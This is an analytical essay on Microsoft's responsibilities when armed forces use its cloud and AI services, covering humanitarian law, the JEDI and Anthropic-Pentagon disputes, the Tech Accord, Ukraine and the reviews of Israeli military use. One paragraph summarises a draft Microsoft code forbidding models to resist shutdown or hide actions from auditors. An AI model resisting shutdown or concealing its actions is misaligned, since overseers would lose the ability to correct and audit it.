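# Microsoft's stance on its responsibilities when its cloud and AI serve armed forces

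## What Microsoft supplies to armed forces, and which rules could bind it

Microsoft is an American technology company that makes Windows and Office and runs Azure, a cloud platform that rents customers storage, computing power and AI services from Microsoft's data centres. Armed forces are among its oldest customers. The US Department of Defense is its largest military customer, and it also sells to foreign militaries, including the Israel Ministry of Defense (IMOD). Since 2017 Microsoft has also said publicly what technology firms owe civilians when states attack one another through computer networks. Both the business and the statements raise the question of what a company owes the people an army watches or attacks when that army uses the company's cloud or AI.

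Microsoft's responsibilities when its cloud and AI serve armed forces depend partly on what it sells, because that determines what the company can know and what it can stop. They also depend on which rules apply to sellers. Few binding rules do, and Microsoft has imposed on itself much of the responsibility it says it has.

### What a military customer buys

Most of what an army buys from Microsoft is what a bank or a hospital buys. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists the company's supplies to the Israel Ministry of Defense (IMOD) as software, professional services (the paid time of its engineers and consultants), Azure cloud services, and Azure AI services including language translation. It also says Microsoft helps the Israeli government protect the country's networks against outside threats. None of these products is a weapon, but they can matter a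 good deal to an intelligence operation even if no one designed them for that use. Translation can turn intercepted calls into text that an analyst can search, and cheap storage affects how many calls an agency can afford to keep.

How Microsoft delivers a product matters as much as what the product does, because delivery affects what Microsoft can see and whether it can stop the customer's use. On-premises software runs on the customer's own machines. Once an army has installed a database on its servers, Microsoft can withhold updates and support, but the program will generally keep working, and Microsoft says it cannot see what the customer does with it. Cloud services run on Microsoft's equipment. Microsoft has to meter their use to bill for it, so its business records (accounts, contracts, emails, usage figures) show which services a customer runs, where, and in what volume. It can also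 stop a service by disabling the customer's subscription.

That gives a cloud seller more control than a seller of installed software has, though not necessarily much knowledge. A usage record might show that a ministry's storage had grown tenfold, but not whether the files were payroll or recorded phone calls. Finding out would require opening the customer's files, which Microsoft says it does not do in this type of investigation, on privacy grounds. A Microsoft engineer whom the customer pays to help build a system, however, will usually learn what the system is for. If the work is classified, an employee with a security clearance may be unable to share that knowledge with the colleagues who check compliance.

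### The law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law, which includes the Geneva Conventions, limits how the parties to a war may fight and protects civilians. It binds those parties, meaning states and organised armed groups, and individuals, whom courts can punish for war crimes. A company does not become a party to a war by selling to one side. The International Criminal Court cannot try a company because its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, covers only individuals, but some national legal systems allow prosecutors to charge companies. The legal risk falls first on people such as executives, sales staff and engineers.

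A civilian who assists a war crime can be guilty alongside the soldier who commits it, but supplying an army that fights lawfully is not assisting a crime. Courts consider both the help and the helper's state of mind, and the standards for state of mind differ. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and for Sierra Leone convicted people whose help had a substantial effect on a crime and who knew that it would assist. Article 25 of the Rome Statute is stricter in one respect, because it requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a supplier interested only in its fee would seldom have that purpose. But the article also covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit it.

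In the best-known case against suppliers, a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow in 1946. The pest-control firm had supplied the gas Zyklon B to concentration camps. The gas had a legitimate use against lice, so the prosecution had to show that the accused knew the SS was killing people with it. The court convicted the owner and his deputy and acquitted a technician who had no power over the sales.

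Cloud storage is an even more general product than a pesticide, and a seller that does not open customer content will rarely know of a particular crime. Knowing that a customer is fighting a war, even a brutal one, probably falls short of the standard. But an executive who renews the service after reading detailed, credible reports about a specific use will find it harder to plead ignorance. Microsoft's refusal to look inside customers' files protects privacy, but it also limits what the company knows.

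Humanitarian law affects the safety of a supplier's staff as well as the supplier's guilt. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross set out three conditions for direct participation in its 2009 guidance. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or to inflict death or destruction on protected people and objects, the harm must follow directly from the act, and the act must be meant to support one side against another. An engineer who keeps a general storage service running is too far from any harm to meet these conditions, but one who adjusts a targeting system during an operation might well meet them, whether or not the operation is lawful.

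For objects, the corresponding concept is the military objective. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines it as an object that by its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data centre that hosts an army's command system could meet this definition through use alone, even if it also stores a hospital's records. The attacker would still have to take precautions and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, but the hospital would be at risk because it shared a data centre with the army, which it had not chosen to do.

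### The UN Guiding Principles and the contract

A company may help cause serious harm in many ways without anyone in it committing a crime. The main standard for such cases is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not themselves legally binding. Under them, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing effort to find, prevent and address harm to people's rights from its business. In wartime, it should also respect humanitarian law.

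What the company should do about a given harm depends on how it is connected to it:

- **It causes the harm** if its own conduct brings the harm about, as Microsoft would if it unlawfully handed a dissident's emails to a government. It should stop and provide a remedy.
- **It contributes** if its conduct helps or encourages someone else to do the harm. Engineers who tailor a database for a surveillance programme that they know to be abusive would put their employer here. The company should end its own part, use its leverage over the other party, and share in the remedy.
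- **It is directly linked** if a customer does the harm by means of the company's product, and the company has not contributed. It should use what leverage it has, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship. The Principles do not require it to provide the remedy itself.

Disputes about cloud providers are likely to be about whether a provider contributed to a harm or was only directly linked to it. Selling ordinary storage looks like direct linkage. But a provider runs a cloud service continuously, and the UN human rights office advised in 2017, with banks in mind, that a company may come to contribute to a harm linked to it if it knows or should know of the harm and takes no reasonable steps. Microsoft describes its human rights programme as aligned with the Principles and uses their three categories, but does not say which one describes its connection to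 any particular military customer.

The rules with the most immediate force are Microsoft's own terms of service, which bind every customer and include an Acceptable Use Policy and, for AI, an Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct. In the April 2025 version of that code, Microsoft forbade customers to let AI make decisions that may cause physical harm or affect human rights without appropriate human oversight. It also forbade unlawful surveillance and the persistent tracking of a person without valid consent. Customers who build autonomous systems must give people the means to monitor those systems and intervene, especially before irreversible actions.

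The code does not mention weapons or armed forces. One clause prohibits use "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals", which, read literally, would rule out targeting altogether. Microsoft knowingly sells AI to armies, so it presumably does not read the clause that way. Another clause bars support for "unlawful" cyberattacks, which leaves room for lawful ones. Microsoft therefore largely decides what the terms mean for a ministry of defence, and it also decides whether to enforce them. A customer that breaks the code may lose access "at Microsoft's sole discretion", but the code does not oblige Microsoft to cut it off. The people in the customer's databases are not parties to the contract.

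### The 2018 case for staying in

Microsoft gave its fullest explanation for selling to the military during a dispute over the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract. JEDI was a Pentagon plan to move much of the department's computing onto a single company's cloud, for up to $10 billion over ten years. Google dropped out of the bidding in October 2018, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. Days later, a group signing as Microsoft employees published an open letter urging the company not to bid. They quoted a Pentagon official as saying the programme was about increasing the department's lethality, and objected that secrecy made it nearly impossible for workers to know what they would be building.

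Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied later that month in a company blog post, *Technology and the US military*. Microsoft had by then worked with the department for four decades, and its products were in use on American bases, ships and aircraft. Smith wrote that he believed in a strong defence of the United States and wanted its forces to have the nation's best technology, including Microsoft's. He accepted that AI raises new ethical questions about weapons and war, and said the company would take them up through the country's democratic processes. He acknowledged that some employees disagreed, and said anyone who did not want to work on a project could look for another one inside the company, with help from human resources.

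The offer to move staff addresses the employee's conscience but doesn't change the project. Smith defends the project itself elsewhere in the post, partly by arguing that withdrawing from the military market would reduce Microsoft's opportunity to take part in the debate over how the technology is used.

This argument seems hasty, because a company can speak about military AI without selling any. Selling does add access to officials and first-hand knowledge of how the tools perform, which have some value. But influence over a customer also depends on being able to refuse, and Smith gave up most of that ability in the same post by promising that the military would have access to the best technology Microsoft creates. He also named no outcome that would show engagement had failed, so his argument supports staying whatever the customer does.

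Microsoft won the Pentagon's JEDI cloud computing contract in 2019. Amazon challenged the award, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. In 2022 it chose Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle to share the replacement.

### The Anthropic dispute as a test of influence

Smith's argument was tested in early 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was renegotiating its terms with the Pentagon and refused to drop two limits. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft's brief in Anthropic case shows new alliance*, these banned using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, under a statute aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

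The next day, in a proposed friend-of-the-court brief, Microsoft (2026) asked the judge to suspend the designation for existing contracts. The company had money at stake because it builds Anthropic's models into products it sells to the department, and the Pentagon had given itself six months to switch but its contractors no time. Most of the brief is about that disruption and the precedent of settling a contract dispute with a label never before publicly applied to an American company. Microsoft also backs two limits of its own in the brief. It opposes the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance, and it opposes any arrangement under which "autonomous machines could independently start a war".

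Both limits are narrower than they may sound. Anthropic had refused to support fully autonomous weapons, but Microsoft's limit covers only machines starting a war, not a drone that picks its own targets in a war already under way. Smith used similar wording in 2018, when he wrote that no military wants to discover that machines have started a war. The word "domestic" excludes foreigners from the surveillance limit, although Microsoft says elsewhere, with no such restriction, that it does not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft also told the court that its position was consistent with the law and that the government acknowledged this. If so, the limits add little to what the government already accepts.

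Still, a major contractor opposed its own customer in open court, roughly the kind of engagement Smith had said staying in would make possible. In late March, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the designation. Posner (2026), in *Microsoft's Anthropic Brief Is About More Than AI*, counted Microsoft among those applauding and thought the ruling vindicated the argument that the government cannot brand a company a security threat for raising concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is hard to say how much Microsoft's brief influenced the ruling. By September, the Pentagon was nonetheless close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

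Microsoft is one of eight companies that agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, in deals announced on 1 May 2026 in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The department's stated aims included helping "warfighter decision-making", according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), which questioned the deals. The agreed standard is "lawful operational use". ThePrint's *Tech firms including Microsoft & Amazon hand Pentagon more control over AI systems* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described this standard as giving the Pentagon wide leeway, which could extend to help with targeting, and as much weaker than what Anthropic had wanted. A person familiar with Nvidia's agreement told Bloomberg that Nvidia had accepted no restrictions beyond US law and the constitution, and that its deal covered the development of autonomous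 weapons. Nobody has said the same of Microsoft's agreement, and a Microsoft spokesperson declined to comment.

It is not publicly known whether Microsoft wrote the two limits from its brief into its own contract seven weeks later. The record supports a modest version of the 2018 argument, since Microsoft did use its position to speak, at some risk to a valuable relationship. But the record does not show that Microsoft won any restriction that American law did not already contain. With eight suppliers on the list, a single supplier has little bargaining power. Anthropic insisted on written restrictions and lost the work, and one of the Pentagon officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the department wanted to avoid depending on any one company or set of limitations.

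Microsoft's newest statement of principle changes this less than its title suggests. In September 2026 the company opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft rulebook for the MAI models it develops itself. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) sets out the draft's main provisions: a model must never resist interruption or shutdown, must not hide its actions from human auditors, and must fail at a task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. Those rules would matter on a battlefield, but they concern human control of the model, and an army can fully control a system while using it against people it has no right to attack. Hennis also points out that the draft does not cover other companies' models merely because Microsoft hosts them, that it leaves contract terms unchanged, and that Microsoft is not yet training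 its models on it.

### Foreign armies

Smith's post left open how Microsoft would deal with other countries' militaries. He wrote that the company would need to "work through these issues in other countries" and would do so thoughtfully. Much of his reasoning is hard to apply abroad. He appealed to the debt that people living in the United States owe to those who defend it, which a Microsoft executive in Seattle does not owe to a foreign army. He also relied on civilian control of the American military by the executive, Congress and the courts, and some customers' countries lack such control. The company presumably also has a weaker voice in public debate abroad than at home.

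Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered a broader principle in February 2019, when employees objected to an army contract for augmented-reality headsets. He told CNN that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that people in democracies have elected to protect their freedoms. This principle covers some foreign armies, but it depends on how a government came to power, not on how its forces behave. It also offers no protection to a civilian under surveillance by another country's army, who has no vote there. The democratic processes both men relied on therefore do not represent the person most likely to be harmed.

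Foreign defense ministries have less leverage over Microsoft than the Pentagon does. They cannot do to Microsoft what the Pentagon did to Anthropic, so the company is freer to refuse them. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud and AI services used by Israel's Ministry of Defense (IMOD). It has announced no comparable step against the US military.

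## The promise to defend everyone and attack no one, and its test in Ukraine

In February 2017, twenty months before Brad Smith defended the company's Pentagon work, Microsoft proposed rules to protect civilians from hacking by states. Smith presented them at the RSA Conference, an annual meeting of the computer security industry, and in a blog post, *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017). He wanted governments to adopt a peacetime counterpart to the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in wartime, and technology companies to promise to defend every customer and help attack none. Five years later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Microsoft had to decide what that promise meant in a war.

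### The Digital Geneva Convention

The treaty's binding duties would have fallen on governments, which would have agreed not to aim cyberattacks at the private sector or critical infrastructure, or to steal intellectual property by hacking. They would have helped companies detect attacks and recover from them, and reported software flaws to the vendor instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. Microsoft was asking states to limit their cyberweapons, not to give them up. Its terms, as listed in *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a 2017 law journal note by Sheikh-Khalil, also included restraint in developing such weapons, a commitment not to spread them, and limits on offensive operations to avoid mass damage.

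The duty to report flaws would have helped Microsoft as well as its customers. *Going on the offensive* (Bogaciov, 2026) describes EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency reportedly built to exploit a flaw in Windows and kept for intelligence work. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole the tool and leaked it in 2017. Within weeks, criminals or states had built it into WannaCry, ransomware that spread to more than 200,000 machines in some 150 countries and paralysed hospitals. That June, NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine and widely attributed to Russian military hackers, also used EternalBlue and cost companies around the world nearly $10 billion.

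To enforce the treaty, Smith wanted an independent organisation modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would examine attacks and publish evidence of which state was behind them. Exposure was the only penalty he proposed. Sheikh-Khalil doubted that such inspectors would get into a government's computers, and noted that states can hide hackers more easily than nuclear facilities. The digital rights group Access Now preferred common standards of evidence that many organisations could apply. Its paper *A Digital Rights Approach to the Tech Accord* (2018) argued that a single body would struggle to resist political pressure.

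The companies, for their part, would voluntarily act as a "neutral Digital Switzerland", protecting customers everywhere and offering security patches to every user, whoever the attacker was. Smith described this as "100 percent defense and zero percent offense".

None of this governs what an army does with a cloud it rents. An intelligence unit that stores intercepted phone calls on Azure is not hacking a bank or a power grid. The treaty also concerned peacetime, and Access Now pointed out in 2018 that it left states' wartime conduct unaddressed. The group also worried that borrowing the language of war might encourage states to see themselves as permanently at war online and so free to use more force. The only part of the plan that applied to Microsoft's military sales was the promise not to assist in attacks, and its effect depended heavily on how the companies worded it.

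### The Tech Accord and the word "innocent"

On 17 April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Signing pledge to fight cyberattacks, 34 leading companies promise equal protection* (2018) lists the founding signatories, including Cisco, Dell, Facebook, Nokia, Oracle, SAP and security firms such as FireEye, Symantec and Trend Micro. Amazon and Google, Microsoft's main cloud rivals, did not sign, and neither did Apple. By April 2023 the Accord had 156 signatories, according to Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Building a Voice for Peace and Security Online* (2023).

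In the text of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, the companies make four commitments:

- They will protect all their users and customers everywhere, including governments, whatever the attacker's motive.
- They will oppose cyberattacks on innocent citizens and enterprises.
- They will give users, customers and developers information and tools to protect themselves.
- They will work with one another and with like-minded groups to share information on threats and disclose flaws responsibly.

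The second commitment is narrower than Smith's 2017 proposal that companies pledge "no efforts to assist in offensive actions anywhere". In the Accord, companies promise not to help governments launch cyberattacks "against innocent citizens and enterprises from anywhere". "Anywhere" now refers to where an attack comes from, and the promise covers only attacks on "innocent" targets.

Under the 2017 wording, a company could not help the Pentagon break into an enemy's air-defence network, but the Accord's second commitment allows this because such a network is neither a citizen nor an enterprise. A company could also help a government attack a ransomware gang, or a firm that the government regards as a front for a hostile state, because the text does not define innocence or specify who decides. The clause also covers only cyberattacks, so it does not apply when an army searches recorded calls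 on a rented cloud to choose targets for an air strike, even if the people hit are innocent.

The narrower wording may simply have been realistic. US Cyber Command, part of Microsoft's largest military customer, has followed a doctrine of "defend forward" since 2018 (Tan, 2026, *Going on the Offensive*). This doctrine involves operating inside adversaries' networks. Six months after signing the Accord, Smith promised the US military the best technology Microsoft makes. Microsoft would struggle to honour both that promise and the 2017 wording.

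But the signatories have continued to advertise a broader pledge than the one they signed. In their launch announcement, they summarised it as not helping governments launch cyberattacks, leaving out the word "innocent". In their 2023 report, they described it as a commitment not to take part in offensive cyber operations. The Accord also has no procedure for deciding whether a signatory has broken it. Signatories promise only to report publicly on their progress, and Access Now observed that the Accord did not commit them to any process for assessing their own efforts.

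### What became of the two proposals

Governments have not adopted a Digital Geneva Convention or created the attribution body. Talks at the United Nations have instead produced a permanent forum on states' conduct in cyberspace, the Global Mechanism, whose first official meeting was due in July 2026. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord welcomed the forum in its 2026 annual report but regretted that every member state must agree to any decision, which favours weak agreements. The more concrete step for wartime came in December 2025, when the prosecutor's office at the International Criminal Court published a policy on how it will apply existing law on war crimes and other international crimes to conduct in cyberspace.

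Meanwhile, states have become more willing to attack. On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that directs the US government to authorise vetted private companies to run offensive operations, under federal oversight, against suspected foreign criminal hacking groups (described in the law firm Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’*, 2026). Smith had asked companies to renounce helping with attacks, and this program would go further by having some of them carry out attacks themselves.

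In its latest statement on offensive operations, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord opposes private "hack back", meaning retaliation by a company outside its own systems, and says technology companies should not conduct offensive operations. It treats government-led disruption differently, accepting that it "may include lawfully bounded private-sector technical assistance". The statement is undated, but Tan cited it on 7 October 2026.

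That is a retreat from 2017, when Smith wanted to rule out assistance as well. The statement does not limit assistance to work such as court-ordered seizures of criminals' servers, though on a generous reading that is what the signatories have in mind. Microsoft had begun similar work by 2016, when it obtained American court orders to take over internet domains from a hacking group linked to a state. By February 2017 it had taken down 60 domains. But under the statement, a company that writes the tool, finds the flaw and leaves a government officer to launch the attack could also claim to be only assisting.

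### What Microsoft did for Ukraine

*Defending Ukraine* (2022) is Microsoft's fullest account of its work in the war. It appeared on 22 June, four months after the invasion. Most of its figures on cyberattacks come from the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center, a team that looks for intrusions in the 24 trillion signals Microsoft receives each day from devices and cloud services. The team saw Russian military hackers launch data-destroying software against 19 Ukrainian government and infrastructure bodies on 23 February, hours before troops crossed the border. By June it had counted attempted attacks on 48 Ukrainian agencies and enterprises. A separate research group, the AI for Good Lab, tracked traffic to Russian propaganda sites.

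A week before the invasion, the Ukrainian government still ran entirely on servers in its own buildings, because the law barred agencies from using the public cloud. Parliament changed the law on 17 February. Within ten weeks, Microsoft and Ukrainian officials had moved many of the central government's most important operations and data to the cloud, hosted in data centres across Europe. Microsoft provided free services for the move, which it valued at $107 million, to 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned enterprises. One of Russia's early cruise missile attacks targeted a government data centre. Microsoft says the move helped Ukraine sustain its "civil and military operations".

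Besides hosting data, Microsoft helped protect Ukrainian devices. Its Defender security software has a feature called controlled folder access, which stops untrusted programs from changing protected files. Each organisation's administrators normally turn it on, but the Ukrainian government used special legal measures to let Microsoft do so remotely, on devices throughout the government and across the country.

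Outside Ukraine, Microsoft detected Russian attempts to break into 128 organisations in 42 countries. About half of the organisations were government agencies, and 63 percent of the activity involved NATO members. The intruders succeeded 29 percent of the time, and Microsoft confirmed that they took data in a quarter of those cases. Microsoft acknowledged that these figures probably understate Russia's success, because most victims kept their data on their own servers, where Microsoft sees less.

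Smith drew five conclusions. A country at war must be able to spread its data and digital operations across borders. Better threat intelligence and protective software had helped Ukraine withstand a high share of the destructive attacks. Russia had stepped up its espionage against Ukraine's allies and was running propaganda operations worldwide to support the war. Governments and companies therefore needed a joint strategy to detect, defend against, disrupt and deter these threats.

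Later in the report, Microsoft argues that because companies own and run part of cyberspace, they have a "heightened responsibility" to use the best technology available and sometimes take extraordinary measures to "help defend a country from attack". This is a larger duty than the one to customers that Smith described in 2017, and it raises the question of which countries qualify.

Microsoft put its total help to Ukraine at $239 million by June 2022, including support for businesses, nonprofits and refugees. Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft extends free tech support for Ukraine through 2023* (2022) reported that in November the company promised roughly $100 million more to keep its services free through 2023, bringing the total above $400 million. Much of this is the price Microsoft puts on its own services, so the help probably cost the company less.

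Microsoft treated Russia very differently. On 4 March 2022 it suspended all new sales of its products and services there. Interfax's *Microsoft suspends new sales in Russia* (2022) quotes the announcement, which also said the company was stopping many parts of its Russian business to comply with American, European and British sanctions. Microsoft presented the general halt to new sales separately from these legally required steps, and the halt seems to have been at least partly the company's choice. Employees would later raise it as a precedent in relation to Israel. The halt did not by itself cut off existing Russian customers.

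### The dispute over the evidence

Soon after the June report came out, Suzanne Smalley spoke to a dozen analysts, executives, military practitioners and scholars for CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts question Microsoft’s Ukraine report*. All of them criticised Microsoft for publishing claims without the supporting technical evidence.

Critics objected mainly to a passage on a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, which Microsoft said the Russian military had attacked with a combination of cyber and conventional weapons. Microsoft's evidence was that a Russian group had been moving through the power company's network on 2 March, the day before troops attacked the plant. Thomas Rid, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, replied that the company's network is not the plant, and that moving through a network is not using a weapon. Microsoft had been more careful in April, when it wrote in the summary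 of its *Special Report* on Ukraine that it was "unclear" whether Russian hackers and soldiers were coordinating or just pursuing the same priorities separately.

Michael van Landingham, a former CIA analyst, asked how Microsoft had calculated the 29 percent success rate and what its data might be missing. CyberScoop wrongly applied the figure, which covered targets elsewhere, to attacks on Ukraine. The question is still a good one, because a success rate requires a count of all attempts and Microsoft had only the attempts it detected.

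Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, of the security firm SentinelOne, called the report a "strange lobbying opportunity". His firm competes with Microsoft, but the complaint has some merit. Microsoft, which sells cloud services, notes that it detected Russian intrusions in Latvia and Lithuania but none in Estonia, which had adopted such services. One small country over four months is very weak evidence that the cloud made the difference.

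A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company had wanted to reach policymakers and others without technical training, and that it stood by its findings. That explains the plain style, but Microsoft could still have published a technical annex. The criticism does little to weaken the account of the data transfer or the free services, which matter most for judging Microsoft's role, but it casts more doubt on relying on a company as a witness to attacks. In 2017 Smith said the world needed an independent body to attribute attacks and share the evidence. In 2022 Microsoft was attributing attacks to particular Russian agencies without explaining how, while it worked for one side.

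### Whether a defender can be neutral

If neutrality means protecting any customer under attack, whoever the attacker is, Microsoft could defend Ukraine and remain neutral. The Accord's first commitment includes government customers and applies regardless of the attacker's motives. The test would be whether Microsoft would work as hard to protect a Russian hospital from pro-Ukrainian hackers. *Defending Ukraine* is about Russian operations, so it provides no evidence either way.

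If neutrality means not taking sides in the war, Microsoft gave it up within weeks by serving Ukraine's government free of charge and stopping new sales in Russia. When Microsoft extended its support in November 2022, Smith wrote that Ukraine's defence depended in part on a "digital alliance of countries, companies and nonprofits". According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Microsoft will provide $100 million in technological aid to Ukraine*, Ukraine had given the company an award that summer for businesses that left the Russian market. The Red Cross, to which Smith had compared the technology industry in 2017, could not join such an alliance because it needs both sides to grant it access.

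Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in February 2022 but refused to let other countries pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. By the Swiss standard, Microsoft could halt sales in Russia and still be neutral, but it could not support Ukraine's military operations. The law restricts private suppliers less than states. Under a Hague convention of 1907, a person from a neutral country can generally supply one side without losing neutral status, but loses it by committing hostile acts.

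Smith argued in 2017 that every government, "regardless of its policies or politics", needs technology it can trust. The moral case for helping the victim of an invasion is strong, and Microsoft did not need to be neutral to make it. But a government that expects to end up opposing Washington now has a reason to doubt that Microsoft would keep protecting it.

### Whether defence keeps its protection

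Under humanitarian law, a company's promise only to defend does not in itself make its staff and buildings safe from lawful attack. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Under the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, civilians who defend military targets against enemy attack are taking a direct part in hostilities, but civilians who defend themselves or others against unlawful violence are not.

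The reply that defence differs from attack is still partly right. Blocking malware doesn't destroy anything or injure anyone, and an engineer who keeps Russian software from wiping a hospital's records is protecting civilians from an operation that is very probably illegal. The legal question depends on whose network the engineer protects and how closely the work affects the fighting. Writing a general update for customers worldwide is remote from any battle. Stopping an intrusion into an army's command network during an operation is much closer, and could well count as direct participation. Turning on controlled folder access across a country lies between the two. Lawyers could argue over whether a protective setting harms Russian operations directly enough to count, and the answer might change if the devices belonged to the defence ministry.

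Most of Microsoft's analysts were far from the front, and a Russian strike on Redmond would have meant war with the United States. Staff in Ukraine were more exposed to attack. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities also risk prosecution if the enemy captures them, because they lack the immunity that soldiers have for lawful acts of war.

Microsoft used the phrase "civil and military operations" to praise the cloud, but a Russian lawyer could cite it to argue that a data centre in Poland or the Netherlands was contributing to Ukraine's war effort. The phrase alone would not prove that a particular data centre met the legal test for a military objective. Any strike on one in either country would also be an attack on a NATO member, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the legal test.

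The Red Cross has warned technology companies that their employees may take a direct part in hostilities and that their infrastructure may become a military objective. In 2023 an advisory board it had convened recommended separating, as far as feasible, the digital infrastructure that armed forces use from the infrastructure that civilians depend on. This seems sensible, and would have suited a company that wanted to defend Ukraine's hospitals and ministries without joining its war. But a cloud provider can keep the two apart only if it knows which of a government's systems serve the armed forces.

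## How Microsoft checks on a military customer: the two reviews of Israeli use

Microsoft knew that Israel's defence ministry (IMOD) was a customer, but it had to carry out reviews to find out how the ministry was using its cloud. It did so twice in 2025. In May it announced that it had found no evidence of harm and no breach of its terms. In September, after a press investigation, it disabled part of the ministry's service.

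Both reviews followed the same steps: a customer accepts Microsoft's terms of service when it buys, someone later alleges a breach, and Microsoft reviews the allegation, reaches a finding and decides whether to restrict the service. Outsiders usually have to start the process, because Microsoft says it does not monitor what its customers do. A spokesperson repeated this in December 2026, after two nonprofits complained to the Dutch privacy regulator about an Israeli app that handles Palestinians' entry permits. The remark comes from Yakın Doğu Haber's *Sızdırılan belgeler Microsoft'un İsrail'in gözetleme altyapısındaki rolünü ortaya çıkardı*, a Turkish summary of a Politico story.

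### What the terms prohibit

Microsoft's Acceptable Use Policy covers every Azure service. The current version, part of *For Online Services*, prohibits customers from using a service in a way the law forbids, "to violate the rights of others", or to break into or disrupt other people's systems. The policy does not mention surveillance. It mentions death and serious injury only where a failure of the service could cause them, so that clause does not cover an air strike planned with a service that worked correctly.

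The AI Code of Conduct goes further, with rules on human oversight and on tracking people without consent. Microsoft also requires customers to control who can access their AI systems and to test them continuously, and it forbids predictive profiling that leads to harmful treatment of particular people or groups. However, the code covers only AI services, so it would apply to an intelligence unit that used Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls but not to one that only stored the recordings there.

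This matters because Microsoft (2025), when it announced its second review that August, said its standard terms prohibit storing phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. Neither the policy nor the code contains the phrase "mass surveillance". For storage alone, the claim has to rest on the bans on unlawful use and on violating others' rights. It probably depends mainly on the second, since an army will usually have legal authority at home for its interception. That reading is reasonable, because international human rights law protects privacy, but a customer could not have found it stated explicitly in either document. Microsoft's summaries of its terms have also changed. In May 2025 it said they forbid harm to individuals and organisations. By June 2026 its example of a forbidden use was the mass surveillance of civilian populations.

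If a customer breaks the policy, Microsoft may suspend the service, but only as far as reasonably necessary and normally after giving notice. For AI services, it needs only a reasonable basis to believe that the customer has broken the rules. Microsoft generally does not monitor how customers use its services, but it reserves the right to run automated systems that look for violations in AI use. It can approve some customers for modified abuse monitoring. In its statements on the Israeli case, Microsoft has not said whether IMOD had such an arrangement or whether any automated check flagged a possible violation.

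### The first review

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to the AP, the military was using Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, and could then cross-check the results with its own AI targeting systems. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products* later noted that the AP had also seen internal Microsoft data linking several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Microsoft employees were already protesting, and in October 2024 the company had fired Hossam Nasr after he helped organise an unauthorised vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza.

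Microsoft responded with an internal review and hired an outside firm for additional fact-finding. In an unsigned blog post on 15 May 2025, Microsoft said that after interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its Azure and AI technologies to target or harm people in the Gaza conflict. It also said it had found no evidence that IMOD had broken Microsoft's terms. The company did not name the outside firm or release its report, and it did not answer when the AP asked whether either review team had consulted the Israeli military (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*).

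The post also disclosed that Microsoft had given the Israeli government limited emergency support in the weeks after 7 October to help rescue hostages, including special access beyond its commercial agreements. It approved some requests and denied others. Microsoft could apparently check these uses before supplying the service because the requests were out of the ordinary. It has not said what it refused or why, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the check was. Rescue operations can also kill many civilians. Biesecker and colleagues cite a raid in June 2024 that freed four hostages and killed at least 274 Palestinians, though they do not link Microsoft's help to that raid.

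Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see IMOD's on-premises software or the ministry's government cloud, which other providers support, and the reviews covered neither. Amazon and Google hold the contract for Nimbus, Israel's main government cloud programme.

A finding of "no evidence" is stronger evidence that no harm occurred if the review was likely to detect harm. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially sees a 50 percent chance that the army used Azure to help choose targets. If a review would catch such use nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm, a clean result should lower that estimate to about 9 percent. If the review would catch it only three times in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 41 percent.

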